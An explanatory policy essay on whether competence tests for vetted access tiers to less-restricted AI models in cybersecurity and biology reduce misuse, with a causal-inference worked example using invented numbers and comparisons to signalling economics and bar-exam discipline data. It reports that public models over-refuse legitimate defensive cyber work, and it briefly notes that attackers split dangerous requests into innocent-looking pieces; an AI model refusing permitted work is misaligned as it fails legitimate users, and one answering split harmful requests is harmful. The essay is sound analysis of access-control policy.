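# Do competence tests for access to powerful AI models reduce misuse?

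## Access tiers, competence tests and the problem of selection

Companies that build large AI models restrict what most customers can do with them in cybersecurity and biology, because knowledge that helps a defender or a drug researcher can also help an attacker. Since early 2026, two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered vetted people and organisations a way past some of these restrictions. Applicants submit evidence of who they are and what they do, and the company gives those it approves a model that refuses less. Some of that evidence concerns skill. For example, Anthropic counts professional certificates in penetration testing (breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weak points) towards one of its access levels.

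It is unclear whether competence tests reduce misuse of powerful AI models. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of their effect on misuse in any AI access programme. The direct evidence consists mostly of AI companies' own rules, so firmer evidence has to come from older tests in finance, law and driving.

An *access tier* is a level of permission that lets approved users do things with a model that it refuses to do for others. Different tiers can share the same underlying model. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos, which is open only to vetted users, as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone. Fable has safeguards that step in on risky cyber and biology tasks. A *competence test* is an exam, certification or review of past work that measures skill or knowledge and counts towards access. This includes a reviewer reading an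 applicant's old test report, but not a passport check.

Developers need access tiers because a request often looks the same whoever sends it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code, either to fix the code or to attack whoever runs it. Developers have mostly dealt with this by refusing a wide range of requests. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cyber work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

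### Three kinds of misuse

*Misuse* means causing or attempting prohibited harm by using a model. People who misuse models have very different states of mind, and a test that prevents misuse by some may have no effect on others.

People who deliberately misuse a model plan ahead. For example, a member of a ransomware gang might apply for an access tier in the name of a front company to get help writing code that will lock a hospital's files.

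Opportunistic misuse occurs when someone who already has access finds a chance to misuse it. For example, a security consultant might join the tier for honest work, then use the same access months later to break into a client's mail server during a quarrel over an unpaid invoice.

Inadvertent misuse is prohibited or harmful use that the user did not intend. For example, a security tester might give a model a list of network addresses copied from a client's old contract. If two of the machines on the list now belong to another company, the model will probe those as well, and the tester may never find out.

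OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy forbids dual-use cyber activity carried out with malicious intent, without proper authorisation, or beyond the authorisation granted. Only the first condition depends on intent, and the other two depend on permission, so the angry consultant and the careless tester both break the policy. They would look the same in a simple count of violations unless somebody investigated each case.

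A course in penetration testing could plausibly help the careless tester, since checking what the client has authorised is part of the job. It seems less likely to affect the gang member, beyond giving him one more hurdle.

### Why a low misuse rate proves little

If a developer reported that hardly any certified users in its access tier had misused the model, that result alone would not show why misuse was low.

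Preparing for the exam may have taught people to get permission in writing and to check the target list twice, and they kept doing it. This is a *learning effect*. Or the exam may have changed nobody's behavior, and the record is good because some people who would have done harm failed and stayed out. This *exclusion effect* is also a real benefit, at least where the people refused don't do the same thing with another model.

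Certified users might have behaved just as well without an exam. People who sit a demanding professional exam in security tend to have a job in the field, clients they want to keep, and contracts that specify which systems they may touch, all of which would remain without the certificate. When misuse differs between two groups because their members differed before anyone took a test, the difference is due to *selection*. Behaviour may also change through an *accountability effect*, which occurs when users know that the company has their name, monitors their use and can cut them off. A later section covers this effect, but it matters here because every programme described below runs identity checks and monitoring alongside whatever test it uses.

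An access tier may have a clean record because its test kept out people who would have misused the model (exclusion), or because the people who apply are unlikely to misuse it anyway (selection). Telling the two apart requires knowing what the rejected applicants would have done with access. If they were as harmless as those who passed, rejecting them prevented no misuse.

The misuse rate among admitted users is equally low in all of these cases. Comparing it with the general public's rate does not help much, because the public differs from certified security professionals in age, work, motive and nearly everything else. It would help to compare admitted users with similar people who got the same access without the test, but a developer that requires the test of everyone has no such group.

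### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began in April 2026 by giving an early restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a hand-picked group of organisations that secure important software. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), this programme, Project Glasswing, started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and added 150 organisations in June. The Cyber Verification Program ran alongside it, offering less powerful models at a single level of access.

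The company was slower to open the strongest models to direct use. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt and steer the model directly. A product that runs the model in the background and returns only a suggested patch carries much less risk. But on 6 October 2026, Anthropic opened direct access more widely and split the program into three tiers. Its help article *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules for each tier.

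Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals and organisations can apply, and there is no default limit on users. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks: penetration testing and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier together with the US government. All tiers forbid activities such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

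The evidence for the first two tiers sorts roughly as follows. Not every Red Team applicant needs every item.

| Kind of evidence | Defense Access | Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | None | Offensive security certifications such as OSCP, GPEN or CREST Registered Tester; published research or conference talks; a redacted test report; a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw |
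| Identity | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie; for organisations, also legal name, address and registration number | The same as for organisations in Defense Access; a smaller testing firm also needs a registration at least one year old |
| Affiliation | An email address at the organisation's domain, if it has one; a description of the security work | The testing team's name, lead and rough headcount; a sector registry listing; membership of a professional body; a testing accreditation; public information about the firm's services |
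| Security practice | Multi-factor login; new API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days | Login that resists phishing; key replacement; company accounts and devices; outbound network controls; background checks; proof of a security programme; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance |

A few of these items do not fit neatly into their categories. A description of the work is a statement of purpose, and it is classed under affiliation only because it shows what sort of team the applicant belongs to. A testing accreditation such as CREST's belongs to the firm and is some evidence of skill as well as membership. Background checks come from Anthropic's list of security controls, but they are the only item that concerns a person's past conduct. The applicant organisation attests that it has them in place.

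Defense Access has no competence test. Independent researchers get in by proving their identity, describing their work and accepting the terms, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. From 15 December 2026, the program will tighten account security by requiring phishing-resistant login and no longer allowing long-lived keys.

In Red Team Access, how much a certificate matters depends on the applicant. An in-house corporate team or a government team can offer certified members, public evidence of its work, or a redacted internal report. An established testing firm needs only one of the following in its own name: authority to assign numbers in the public catalogue of software flaws, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a recent credit for finding a flaw, or a testing accreditation. The firm can therefore qualify without any certified employees and, if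 it relies on its membership of the forum, without anyone at Anthropic assessing its skill.

A smaller testing firm with none of those proofs must have at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It also needs a year-old registration, public information about its services, and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. This is the only route that requires anyone to have passed an exam.

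The tier allows up to 75 users, and at that limit 73 of them might never have taken a test of any kind. A small firm will probably have far fewer people, and Anthropic's help article gives seat limits but not the number of firms or users that have joined. Still, no rule requires the remaining users to be tested. An approved firm can add people later without applying again, as long as they are on the team named in the application and meet the security requirements. Neither condition involves a certificate. Every administrator in the organisation's developer account also takes up a seat, including any who never test anything.

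A misuse rate for Red Team Access would cover whole organisations, and most of the users in it may never have demonstrated their skills to anyone. If the rate were low, the certificates could hardly explain the lack of misuse among the 73. The cause might instead be the background checks, the monitoring or their employer's rules.

An organisation that applies for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access receives Defense Access while the review continues, and keeps it if its Red Team application is refused. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence. The test in this program therefore mostly determines how much access an organisation gets, and an organisation that falls short still has the lower tier and the public models.

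Approval is also limited by default to security work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research (hunting for flaws in other companies' software under rules those companies set, usually for a reward). A testing firm needs a second approval to work for clients, and Anthropic treats serving customers without one as grounds for removal. A certified, well-meaning firm could easily break this rule by accident.

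Specialized Access is the tier above these, and its published requirements do not mention any certification. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and list what they cannot do in the tier below. They also need extra controls, such as single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak

OpenAI acted earlier and began with identity checks. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify themselves online with a photo of a government ID, processed by the verification company Persona, according to a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Businesses could request access for a whole team at once. In its developer guide *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI stated that it aimed for very few users to need to join.

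In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and adding higher tiers with a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI argued that it should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It preferred clear and objective criteria, above all identity verification, which it could automate over time. It did not name skill as a criterion, and a hard exam would work against its aim of reaching as many legitimate defenders as possible, large and small.

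In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the controls as identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations. It also reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests that OpenAI had put together, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with public access and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with Red access, completed 95.0%. For the most offensive kinds of work, then, Blue access hardly differed from public access, and the large difference was between Blue and Red. The figures come from OpenAI's own internal evaluation and measure willingness to answer, not how much harm an ill-meaning user could do with the answers.

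The rules have changed since August. The launch announcement described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, according to OpenAI, only organisations could apply for Red, although a few individuals might have access as exceptions. Blue has also become narrower for the newest models. GPT-6 Sol refuses less under Blue, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. The strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires both Red and a separate approval.

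OpenAI's criteria have changed less. The company weighs identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. It may ask an organisation about its cybersecurity capabilities, which is the closest it comes to asking about competence, but it names no exam or certificate. *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI's application form, asks for identification and a professional use case, and says that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

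For individuals, the demanding requirements concern account security. Applicants must be at least 18, pass an identity check, have a paid plan, use a physical security key, and turn on a strict login setting called Advanced Account Security. They can lose approval if they no longer have a registered key. OpenAI has also withdrawn Blue access from some individual accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and invited their owners to apply again. Presumably the fault had let some of those people in. Anyone who later studies misuse among "verified" users would want to know which accounts were affected.

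Anthropic's programme gives some weight to certificates in one tier, and OpenAI's gives them none. A difference in misuse between the two would be very weak evidence about the effect of certificates, because the programmes also differ in their models, customers, forbidden uses and monitoring.

### Programmes for life scientists

The programmes in biology are newer and deal almost entirely with institutions. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. The company would reserve it for organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). By June the preview was open to eligible organisations worldwide, according to Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), but it remains a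 limited release. The first principle on OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, is that the organisation does legitimate scientific research.

A separate tier lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's ordinary models for biology with less friction. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, the authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The form also covers misconduct policies with reporting channels, basic controls against insider threats (such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks), and a named person in charge of watching for those threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI's older *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is a similar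 scheme for select institutions that already have service agreements, and OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security controls.

None of these requirements is a test that an individual scientist must pass. They fall under identity, affiliation and security practice in the classification used for the cyber requirements. If these programmes turn out to have little misuse, competence tests will not be part of the reason.

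Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Anthropic announced in August that it had enrolled the first participants, and by late November researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. In August the company also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats, but these are ordinary subscriptions and lift no safeguards. Neither company appears to have said how many life scientists hold special access.

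### A licence for everyone, or checks for a few

The idea of testing users is older than any of these programmes. *The AI Driver's Licence*, an online policy proposal written when GPT-4o was among the most capable models, would require every user of an "advanced" system to take an online course and pass an exam. It provisionally equates "advanced" with the high-risk category in the European Union's AI Act. The course and exam together would take between five and twelve hours and cost little. Applicants would need valid ID. An international body such as the standards organisation ISO would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit them. Companies that offered advanced systems would have to check their customers' licences. One licence would cover all such systems, and it would not expire unless new models made a reassessment necessary.

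The closest model for this is the research ethics course that PhysioNet, a collection of medical data at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, requires before it shares patient records. The course, from the training provider CITI, takes about five hours and ends in an online exam. Both requirements rely on the learning effect described above, in the hope that people who have studied the risks will act more carefully.

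The proposal's evidence is about keeping people out, rather than training or testing them. It cites a 15% drop in homicides associated with background checks on gun buyers in the United States, and research concluding that the best gun laws regulate who may have a gun. But it leaves background checks out of its own licence because they would add cost and delay and meet more resistance. That leaves the course and the exam, and the proposal offers no evidence that they affect conduct. It does acknowledge that users could turn to systems provided abroad, and that burdensome rules could push the industry into a black market.

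*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes a more selective case for verification. Its first example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone trying to build a virus that escapes the immune system. A safety filter that has only the text to go on must treat both alike. Refusing fails the researcher, which Wybitul calls an over-refusal, while answering helps the attacker, an under-refusal. Attackers can exploit under-refusals by splitting a plainly dangerous request into innocent-looking ones. The filter can also use hints about the user from the conversation, but a user can invent those.

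Wybitul proposes refusing such grey-zone requests by default and allowing them, category by category, for users with credentials that are hard to fake. In a biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an ID check, and information on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. This would reduce both errors, because researchers could get answers that attackers would be refused.

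Verification is easier to justify where a developer already refuses a request, because it gives legitimate users an alternative to accepting the refusal. Where the developer currently answers, verification burdens honest users, who would now have to prove themselves. Wybitul estimates that this burden would be small in biology. Even a crude system that demanded verification for every query about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of all queries, compared with roughly 0.5% that an existing filter refuses by mistake. Verification also ties real names to questions, which invites surveillance, and it can shut out capable researchers in countries where the required certificate does not exist.

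The framework is an untested concept. Its safety claim assumes that a developer can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, which may well be true of some checks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a later proposal for tiered access, makes a more guarded claim. It would tighten identity checks and logging as models become more capable, but it states outright that tiers do not eliminate misuse.

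Wybitul also gives different credentials different purposes. Identity checks, which cost under two dollars a user, are mainly meant to deter people and leave a trail for investigators. Certificates are meant to show that the holder can handle sensitive material responsibly. That is a fair description of a biosafety certificate, which covers safe handling. But the certificates on Anthropic's list are qualifications in offensive security, which show that the holder knows how to break into systems, not that they will do so only with permission.

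## What "reduces misuse" can mean, with a worked example

Whether a test reduces misuse depends on what we compare the outcome with. We could compare users' behavior with how the same users would have behaved if they had never prepared for the test, or compare the amount of misuse with how much there would have been if the developer had let every applicant in. These comparisons can give very different answers.

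### Four outcomes for each applicant

Statisticians describe such comparisons with *potential outcomes*, meaning what would happen to the same person under each condition. The two conditions that matter for an access tier are whether an applicant has access to it (*a*) and whether they have the competence that preparing for the test should give (*k*), such as the habit of checking every target against the client's written permission. Each variable is 1 if the applicant meets the condition and 0 otherwise. Y(a, k) is the misuse the applicant would commit in a year with access *a* and competence *k*.

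Every applicant has four of these outcomes, as a patient does when there are two drugs to take. *Chapter 5* of UC Davis' course notes on causal inference uses the example of aspirin and a blood pressure medicine, where a patient can take either drug alone, both or neither.

The careless tester from the previous section got her target list from an old contract. With access and no training, she lets the model probe a stranger's machines once during the year, so her Y(1, 0) is 1. If a course would have taught her to check the list, her Y(1, 1) is 0. If the developer turns her down and she has no training, her Y(0, 0) is 0 if she gives up and 1 if she makes the same mistake with another model. Her Y(0, 1) is the outcome if she had learned to check the list and the developer still turned her down.

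Nobody can observe more than one of the four. Watching the same person before and after a course does not solve this. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a headache that goes away after an aspirin but might have gone away anyway. Likewise, a tester with one incident before her course and none after it may have moved to a client with tidier records. Averages over groups are easier to learn about than individual effects, and a group's average Y is its yearly misuse rate.

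People without access to the tier can still use other AI. Applicants whom Anthropic refuses, for example, have public models and sometimes a lower tier. Y(0, k) covers whatever the person does with these, so it will often be above zero.

Each condition must also have only one version. Ding gives smoking as an example of a treatment that fails this requirement, because the type of cigarette may matter. People could likewise behave differently when their access is closely monitored, so the comparisons below hold monitoring and identity checks constant.

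Finally, one person's misuse must not depend on who else has access or training. This is doubtful in a testing firm, where a certified tester might correct a colleague's target list. For such cases, *Endogenous Selection and Spillovers* (2026) splits a policy's effect into a direct part, for the people whose own participation it changes, and a spillover part, from the change in participation around them. The example below leaves out spillovers.

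### Defining the four quantities

In these definitions, a positive number means less misuse.

The *learning effect* for one person is Y(1, 0) − Y(1, 1). The person has access in both cases, and only their competence differs. The effect is zero for someone who was already careful and negative for anyone the training makes more harmful.

The *exclusion effect* is the sum of Y(1, k) − Y(0, k) over everyone who fails, where access differs but competence stays the same. The sum is zero if those people would have caused no harm, or if they cause just as much elsewhere.

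*Selection* is the average of Y(1, 0) among those who fail minus its average among those who pass. It compares different people under the same conditions, so it is not a causal effect, but it does distort comparisons between certified and uncertified users. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) defines selection bias as the gap between the difference that a treatment predicts and the difference it causes. The gap arises when people's own behaviour determines who gets the treatment, since that behaviour may be linked to their outcomes.

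This bias can reverse a conclusion. Ding simulates 500 patients and a treatment that lowers their outcome by about 0.5 on average. A perfect doctor, who knows how each patient would respond to the treatment, gives it only to those it would not harm. The treated patients then score 2.17 higher than the untreated ones. When the doctor decides by coin toss instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect.

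The *policy effect* is the total misuse without the test requirement minus the total with it, counting misuse both inside and outside the tier. Zhou and Opacic (2022), in *Marginal Interventional Effects*, explain why this differs from the average treatment effect that studies usually report, which compares everyone getting the treatment with nobody getting it. Real policies usually change the treatment of a few people, who may be quite unlike the average. The relevant comparison is therefore between the average outcome under the new rule and the average under the old one.

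If every applicant would otherwise get access, and none of them has the competence beforehand, the policy effect is the sum of two parts:

Learning: Y(1, 0) − Y(1, k), added up over all applicants

Exclusion: Y(1, k) − Y(0, k), added up over those who fail

In both lines, *k* is a person's competence after the test. Selection has no line of its own, but it affects the total because it determines how much harm the people who fail would have done.

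The misuse rate inside the tier is the average of Y(1, k) among those who pass. It doesn't measure what they would have done without the test, and it excludes everyone who failed.

### Ten thousand applicants

The following numbers are invented. A developer receives 10,000 applications for a tier. 9,000 applicants are careful, and 1% of them would cause an incident in a year, whether or not they were trained. The other 1,000 are careless, and 10% of them would cause an incident in a year without training, compared with 5% with it. Nobody causes more than one incident. The developer cannot tell the two groups apart.

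With no test, everyone gets access. The careful users cause 90 incidents and the careless users cause 100, for a total of 190 and a rate of 1.9%.

Test A reviews applicants' old work reports. It teaches them nothing, but careful people tend to have better reports, so 80% of careful applicants pass and only 20% of careless ones do. The tier then has 7,200 careful users, who cause 72 incidents, and 200 careless users, who cause 20. That is 92 incidents among 7,400 users, or 1.24%.

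Test B is a course with an exam that applicants can retake until they pass, and everyone eventually does. The careful users still cause 90 incidents, but the careless ones now cause 50, which makes 140 incidents among 10,000 users, or 1.4%.

The number of incidents outside the tier depends on *substitution*, which is when refused applicants do the same thing with another model or tool. Inside the tier, the 1,800 careful people who fail Test A would have caused 18 incidents, and the 800 careless people who fail it would have caused 80. The lower rows of the table add back none, half or all of these 98 incidents.

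| | No test | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the tier | 10,000 | 7,400 | 10,000 |
| Incidents in the tier | 190 | 92 | 140 |
| Misuse rate in the tier | 1.9% | 1.24% | 1.4% |
| All incidents, no substitution | 190 | 92 | 140 |
| All incidents, half substitution | 190 | 141 | 140 |
| All incidents, full substitution | 190 | 190 | 140 |

Test A always has the better rate in the tier. If nobody finds a substitute, it also prevents more incidents of misuse than Test B, 98 against 50. If everybody finds one, Test A prevents none, while Test B still prevents 50.

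A developer with only its own records would see the same 1.24% in both cases and could not work out any of the four quantities from it. The learning effect of Test A is zero. Selection is 2.5 percentage points, because those who failed would have had a rate of 3.8% inside the tier. The exclusion effect and the policy effect are each between 0 and 98 incidents, depending on what happens elsewhere.

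Some of Test A's benefit comes from having fewer users. If the developer had instead allocated 7,400 places by lottery, the misuse rate would have stayed at 1.9%, but there would have been about 141 incidents in the tier, 49 fewer than with open access. So if there is no substitution, a lottery would have achieved about half of Test A's reduction of 98 incidents, and the other half depends on whom the test turns away. An average effect would also mislead here, because access leads to 1.9 incidents per 100 applicants overall but 3.8 per 100 among those who fail Test A.

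Test A also turns away 2,600 people, 1,800 of whom are careful. Even with no substitution, the developer turns away about 27 people for each incident it prevents.

### The share of substitution at which the tests are equal

Let *s* be the share of the refused applicants' 98 incidents that happen anyway, somewhere else. Test A then prevents 98 × (1 − s) incidents. Test B prevents 50 whatever *s* is, because it keeps nobody out. The two are equal when

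98 × (1 − s) = 50, so s = 48/98, or about 49%.

Test A prevents more misuse below that share, and Test B prevents more above it. A developer choosing between them would need at least a rough idea of *s*. The next section covers the evidence on *s*.

*s* is a share of incidents, not of people, and the two shares can differ a lot. Suppose that all 800 careless people who fail find another model and the 1,800 careful ones give up. Only 31% of the refused applicants have found a substitute, but they account for 80 of the 98 incidents, so Test A prevents just 18. If instead the careful ones find another model and the careless ones give up, 69% have found a substitute, yet Test A prevents 80 incidents. Surveying refused applicants about whether they now use another model would therefore suggest that Test A works better in the first case, although it works far better in the second.

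The comparison also treats every incident as equally bad. If the incidents among the refused applicants were mostly accidental scans, and those among the trained users included an attack on a hospital, the developer would want to weight them by harm. Y can measure harm instead of the number of incidents, but that would change the point at which the tests are equal.

### Tests that both teach and exclude

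Most real exams probably do some of both. Suppose all 10,000 applicants take the course in Test B and then go through the review in Test A, with the same pass rates as before. The tier then has 7,200 careful users, who cause 72 incidents, and 200 careless but trained users, who cause 10. With no substitution, the total falls from 190 to 82.

The combined test prevents 108 incidents, fewer than the sum of 98 and 50, which is 148, because the two effects overlap. Training would have prevented 40 incidents among the 800 careless people who failed, but refusing them access prevents those incidents anyway.

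This makes it hard to say how much of the benefit is due to learning. If we count the course first, learning prevents 50 incidents and refusing people then prevents another 58. If we count the review first, exclusion prevents 98 and the course prevents only 10 more. Learning therefore accounts for either 46% or 9% of the same reduction, depending on which we count first. For a developer that already runs one of the two, the relevant figure is how many more incidents the other would prevent, which is 58 for the review and 10 for the course.

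The same course lowers the misuse rate by 0.5 percentage points across all applicants but by only 0.14 among those whom Test A admits, because it reaches fewer careless people in that group. Hernán and Robins' *Causal Inference* (2024) explains that an average effect is always specific to a population and its mix of people. Researchers who studied existing tier members could easily miss an effect that small and conclude that training does nothing, although it halves misuse among the careless.

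An optional course can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose the developer admits everyone and 5,000 applicants choose to take the course, 4,900 of them careful and 100 careless. These 5,000 cause 54 incidents, a rate of 1.08%, while the 5,000 who skip the course cause 131, or 2.62%. The course prevented 5 incidents, and selection accounts for the other 72 in the difference of 77. Comparing the two groups would wrongly credit the course with all 77.

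Giving the 5,000 places to applicants at random would have prevented 25 incidents, since 500 careless people would have taken the course instead of 100. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (Yu and Elwert, 2023) measures this sort of mismatch by the covariance between getting a treatment and benefiting from it. In this example the covariance is negative, because the people who would benefit most are the least likely to enrol.

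### Signalling and human capital

If Test A prevents 98 incidents, it reduces misuse, because the people who failed would have caused those incidents if they had been given access. The policy causes this reduction by excluding them. Greater competence has not improved anyone's conduct, and the careless users who passed are as careless as before.

Economists have had a similar disagreement about schooling. People with more education earn more, and the question is whether school made them more productive or merely showed employers who was productive already.

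Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, treats schooling and training as investments that raise people's future earnings by improving their abilities. Test B also improves people's abilities, and they keep what they learn. How widely they can use it may depend on whether it resembles what Becker calls *general* training, which is useful in many firms besides the one that provides it. A tester who learns to get permission in writing can do so with any model, but one who learns only a single developer's rules may have little use for them elsewhere.

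If everyone who fails the combined test goes to another model, the policy still prevents 50 incidents when the lessons are general, because the 800 careless people who failed keep their lower incident rate of 5%. If the lessons apply only inside the tier, those people return to 10%, and the policy prevents only 10 incidents.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, shows that education could raise wages without teaching anything. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units would raise any worker's pay by 1. It would cost a less productive worker 1.5, so those workers get no education, but it would cost a more productive worker only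 0.75, so those workers get the 1.5 units. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is therefore correct.

Test A works more like the sorting in Spence's model, which assumes that education adds nothing to productivity. Spence accepts that sorting may still have social value, because it helps to put the right people in the right jobs. Keeping careless people out of an access tier could be valuable for a similar reason. But a stricter requirement does not always sort better. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units of education separates Spence's two groups completely, so raising it from 1.5 to 1.9 only makes the productive workers get more education. A longer exam could likewise burden careful applicants without keeping out any more careless ones.

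Spence notes that if education is productive enough relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal that distinguishes people. Test B is an extreme case. Everyone gets the certificate, so it doesn't show who is careful, even though the course behind it prevented 50 incidents.

In lecture notes on Spence's paper, Autor stresses that a signal can benefit its sender while creating no net value for society, or even destroying some. Test A comes close to this under full substitution. The people who pass get access and the developer gets a cleaner record, but the total number of incidents doesn't change, and the applicants and reviewers have spent time on the test.

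Becker (1975), in the *Introduction to the Second Edition* of his book on human capital, replied that screening must happen to some extent but explains little of the difference in earnings. One reason he gave was that a year of college cost a typical student at least $6,000 in 1970, and interviews and tests would surely have been a cheaper way to find able workers. Likewise, a developer that uses access tiers only to sort applicants should prefer a quick check over an exam that takes months of study, provided the check sorts them equally well. Requiring months of study is easier to justify if it changes how people behave.

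Economists have since tried to measure the two parts. Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2021), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, used changes in Norway's compulsory schooling laws, which kept some people in school longer than they would have chosen. Employers who know that a law caused the extra schooling have no reason to take it as a sign of ability, so wages should rise only as much as productivity does. If employers do not know, wages also include the value of the signal. Aryal and colleagues estimated that schooling raised workers' wages by 7.9%, with 70% of the increase due to higher productivity and 30% to signalling. These proportions are for Norwegian wages, so we cannot use them to estimate how an exam's effect on misuse would divide. But the study shows that researchers can sometimes separate learning from sorting when something other than people's own choices changes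 who gets the training. A later section discusses how to do this for access tiers.

Spence's model also implies that a test can keep out people who would misuse an AI model only if it is harder or more expensive for them than for everyone else. Education distinguishes productive workers in Spence's model only because it is easier or less expensive for them. Spence adds in a footnote that how hard or expensive a signal is to acquire may be related to one capability and not to another. An exam in penetration testing is easier for skilled people, and may well be easier for careful ones, but there is no obvious reason it would be harder for a skilled person who intends to break the law.

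## Keeping out people who fail the test

A security tester who fails the competence test for an access tier may give up, which prevents any harm she would have caused in the tier. She may try again, in which case failing keeps her out only until she passes. Or she may use a public model, download one without working safeguards, or take a job at a firm already in the tier, since Anthropic lets approved firms add people who hold no certificate.

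Refusing access to someone who fails the test prevents misuse only if that person would have misused the model if given access and has no equally good substitute. A test is better than a lottery at picking out such people only if those who fail would have caused more harm on average than those who pass.

The most useful evidence on whether failing a test predicts misuse comes from the bar exam, which law graduates in nearly every US state must pass before they can practise. State authorities publish many of their disciplinary decisions, so researchers can follow lawyers' records for decades. Misconduct by lawyers is only a rough stand-in for misuse of an AI model.

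### Lawyers who struggled with the bar exam

Several studies have found that lawyers who struggled with the bar exam are more likely to be disciplined later. The law professor Jeffrey Kinsler grouped Tennessee lawyers by how many times they sat it, using results from 2005 to 2014. According to Above the Law's *Failed The Bar Exam?* (2018), those who sat it once had a discipline rate of 8.64 per 1,000, compared with 15.77 for those who sat it twice and 26.32 for those who needed four or more attempts.

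Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, collected the public records of 240,707 California lawyers. They had no individual exam scores, so they estimated them from the typical admission-test results at the lawyers' law schools. In their model, a lawyer who just reached California's pass mark of 1440 out of 2000 has an 8.8% chance of being disciplined over a 35-year career. A lawyer with 1330 points, the lowest pass mark then under discussion, would have a 19% chance. As a rough check, they used the month lawyers joined the bar to estimate separate rates for first-time passers and repeaters, because most people who pass in July are first-time takers, while over half of those who pass in February have failed before. The estimated 35-year rate was about 3.8% for first-time passers and over 12% for repeaters.

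A test can keep out risky people by measuring anything that correlates with risk, even if the questions have nothing to do with conduct. Low scores don't have to cause misconduct for this to work, and Anderson and Muller do not claim that they do.

The same correlation is no evidence that the exam teaches people anything, since high and low scorers could differ just as much if it taught them nothing. In Tennessee, people who passed on the fourth attempt had the worst record, although they had presumably prepared more often than anyone else. Studying probably did not worsen their conduct, since they already differed from first-time passers, but their record gives little reason to think that studying improves conduct.

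A failed test is also less useful to a developer if it adds little to what the developer already knows about the applicant. A study of Connecticut lawyers by Levin and colleagues used individual grades, law schools and exam histories. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* (2022), an article that argues for licensing some graduates without the exam, stresses that only grades and law school rank had independent effects on discipline. Anderson and Muller read the same study as more favourable to the exam. Failing the exam predicted discipline until the researchers controlled for rank and grades, which are closely related to exam scores. Both readings suggest that an authority that has seen a graduate's grades learns little more about future discipline from the exam. A test might likewise add little for an AI developer that already knows an applicant's employer, work history and background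 check results.

Lawyers' jobs may also explain part of the link between exam failure and discipline. Graduates of lower-ranked schools more often work alone or in small firms, where lawyers are disciplined more, often for minor neglect such as not returning calls. In Tennessee, exam failure was more strongly linked to discipline for client neglect and incompetence than to discipline in general. Neglect and incompetence resemble inadvertent misuse of AI models more than deliberate attacks.

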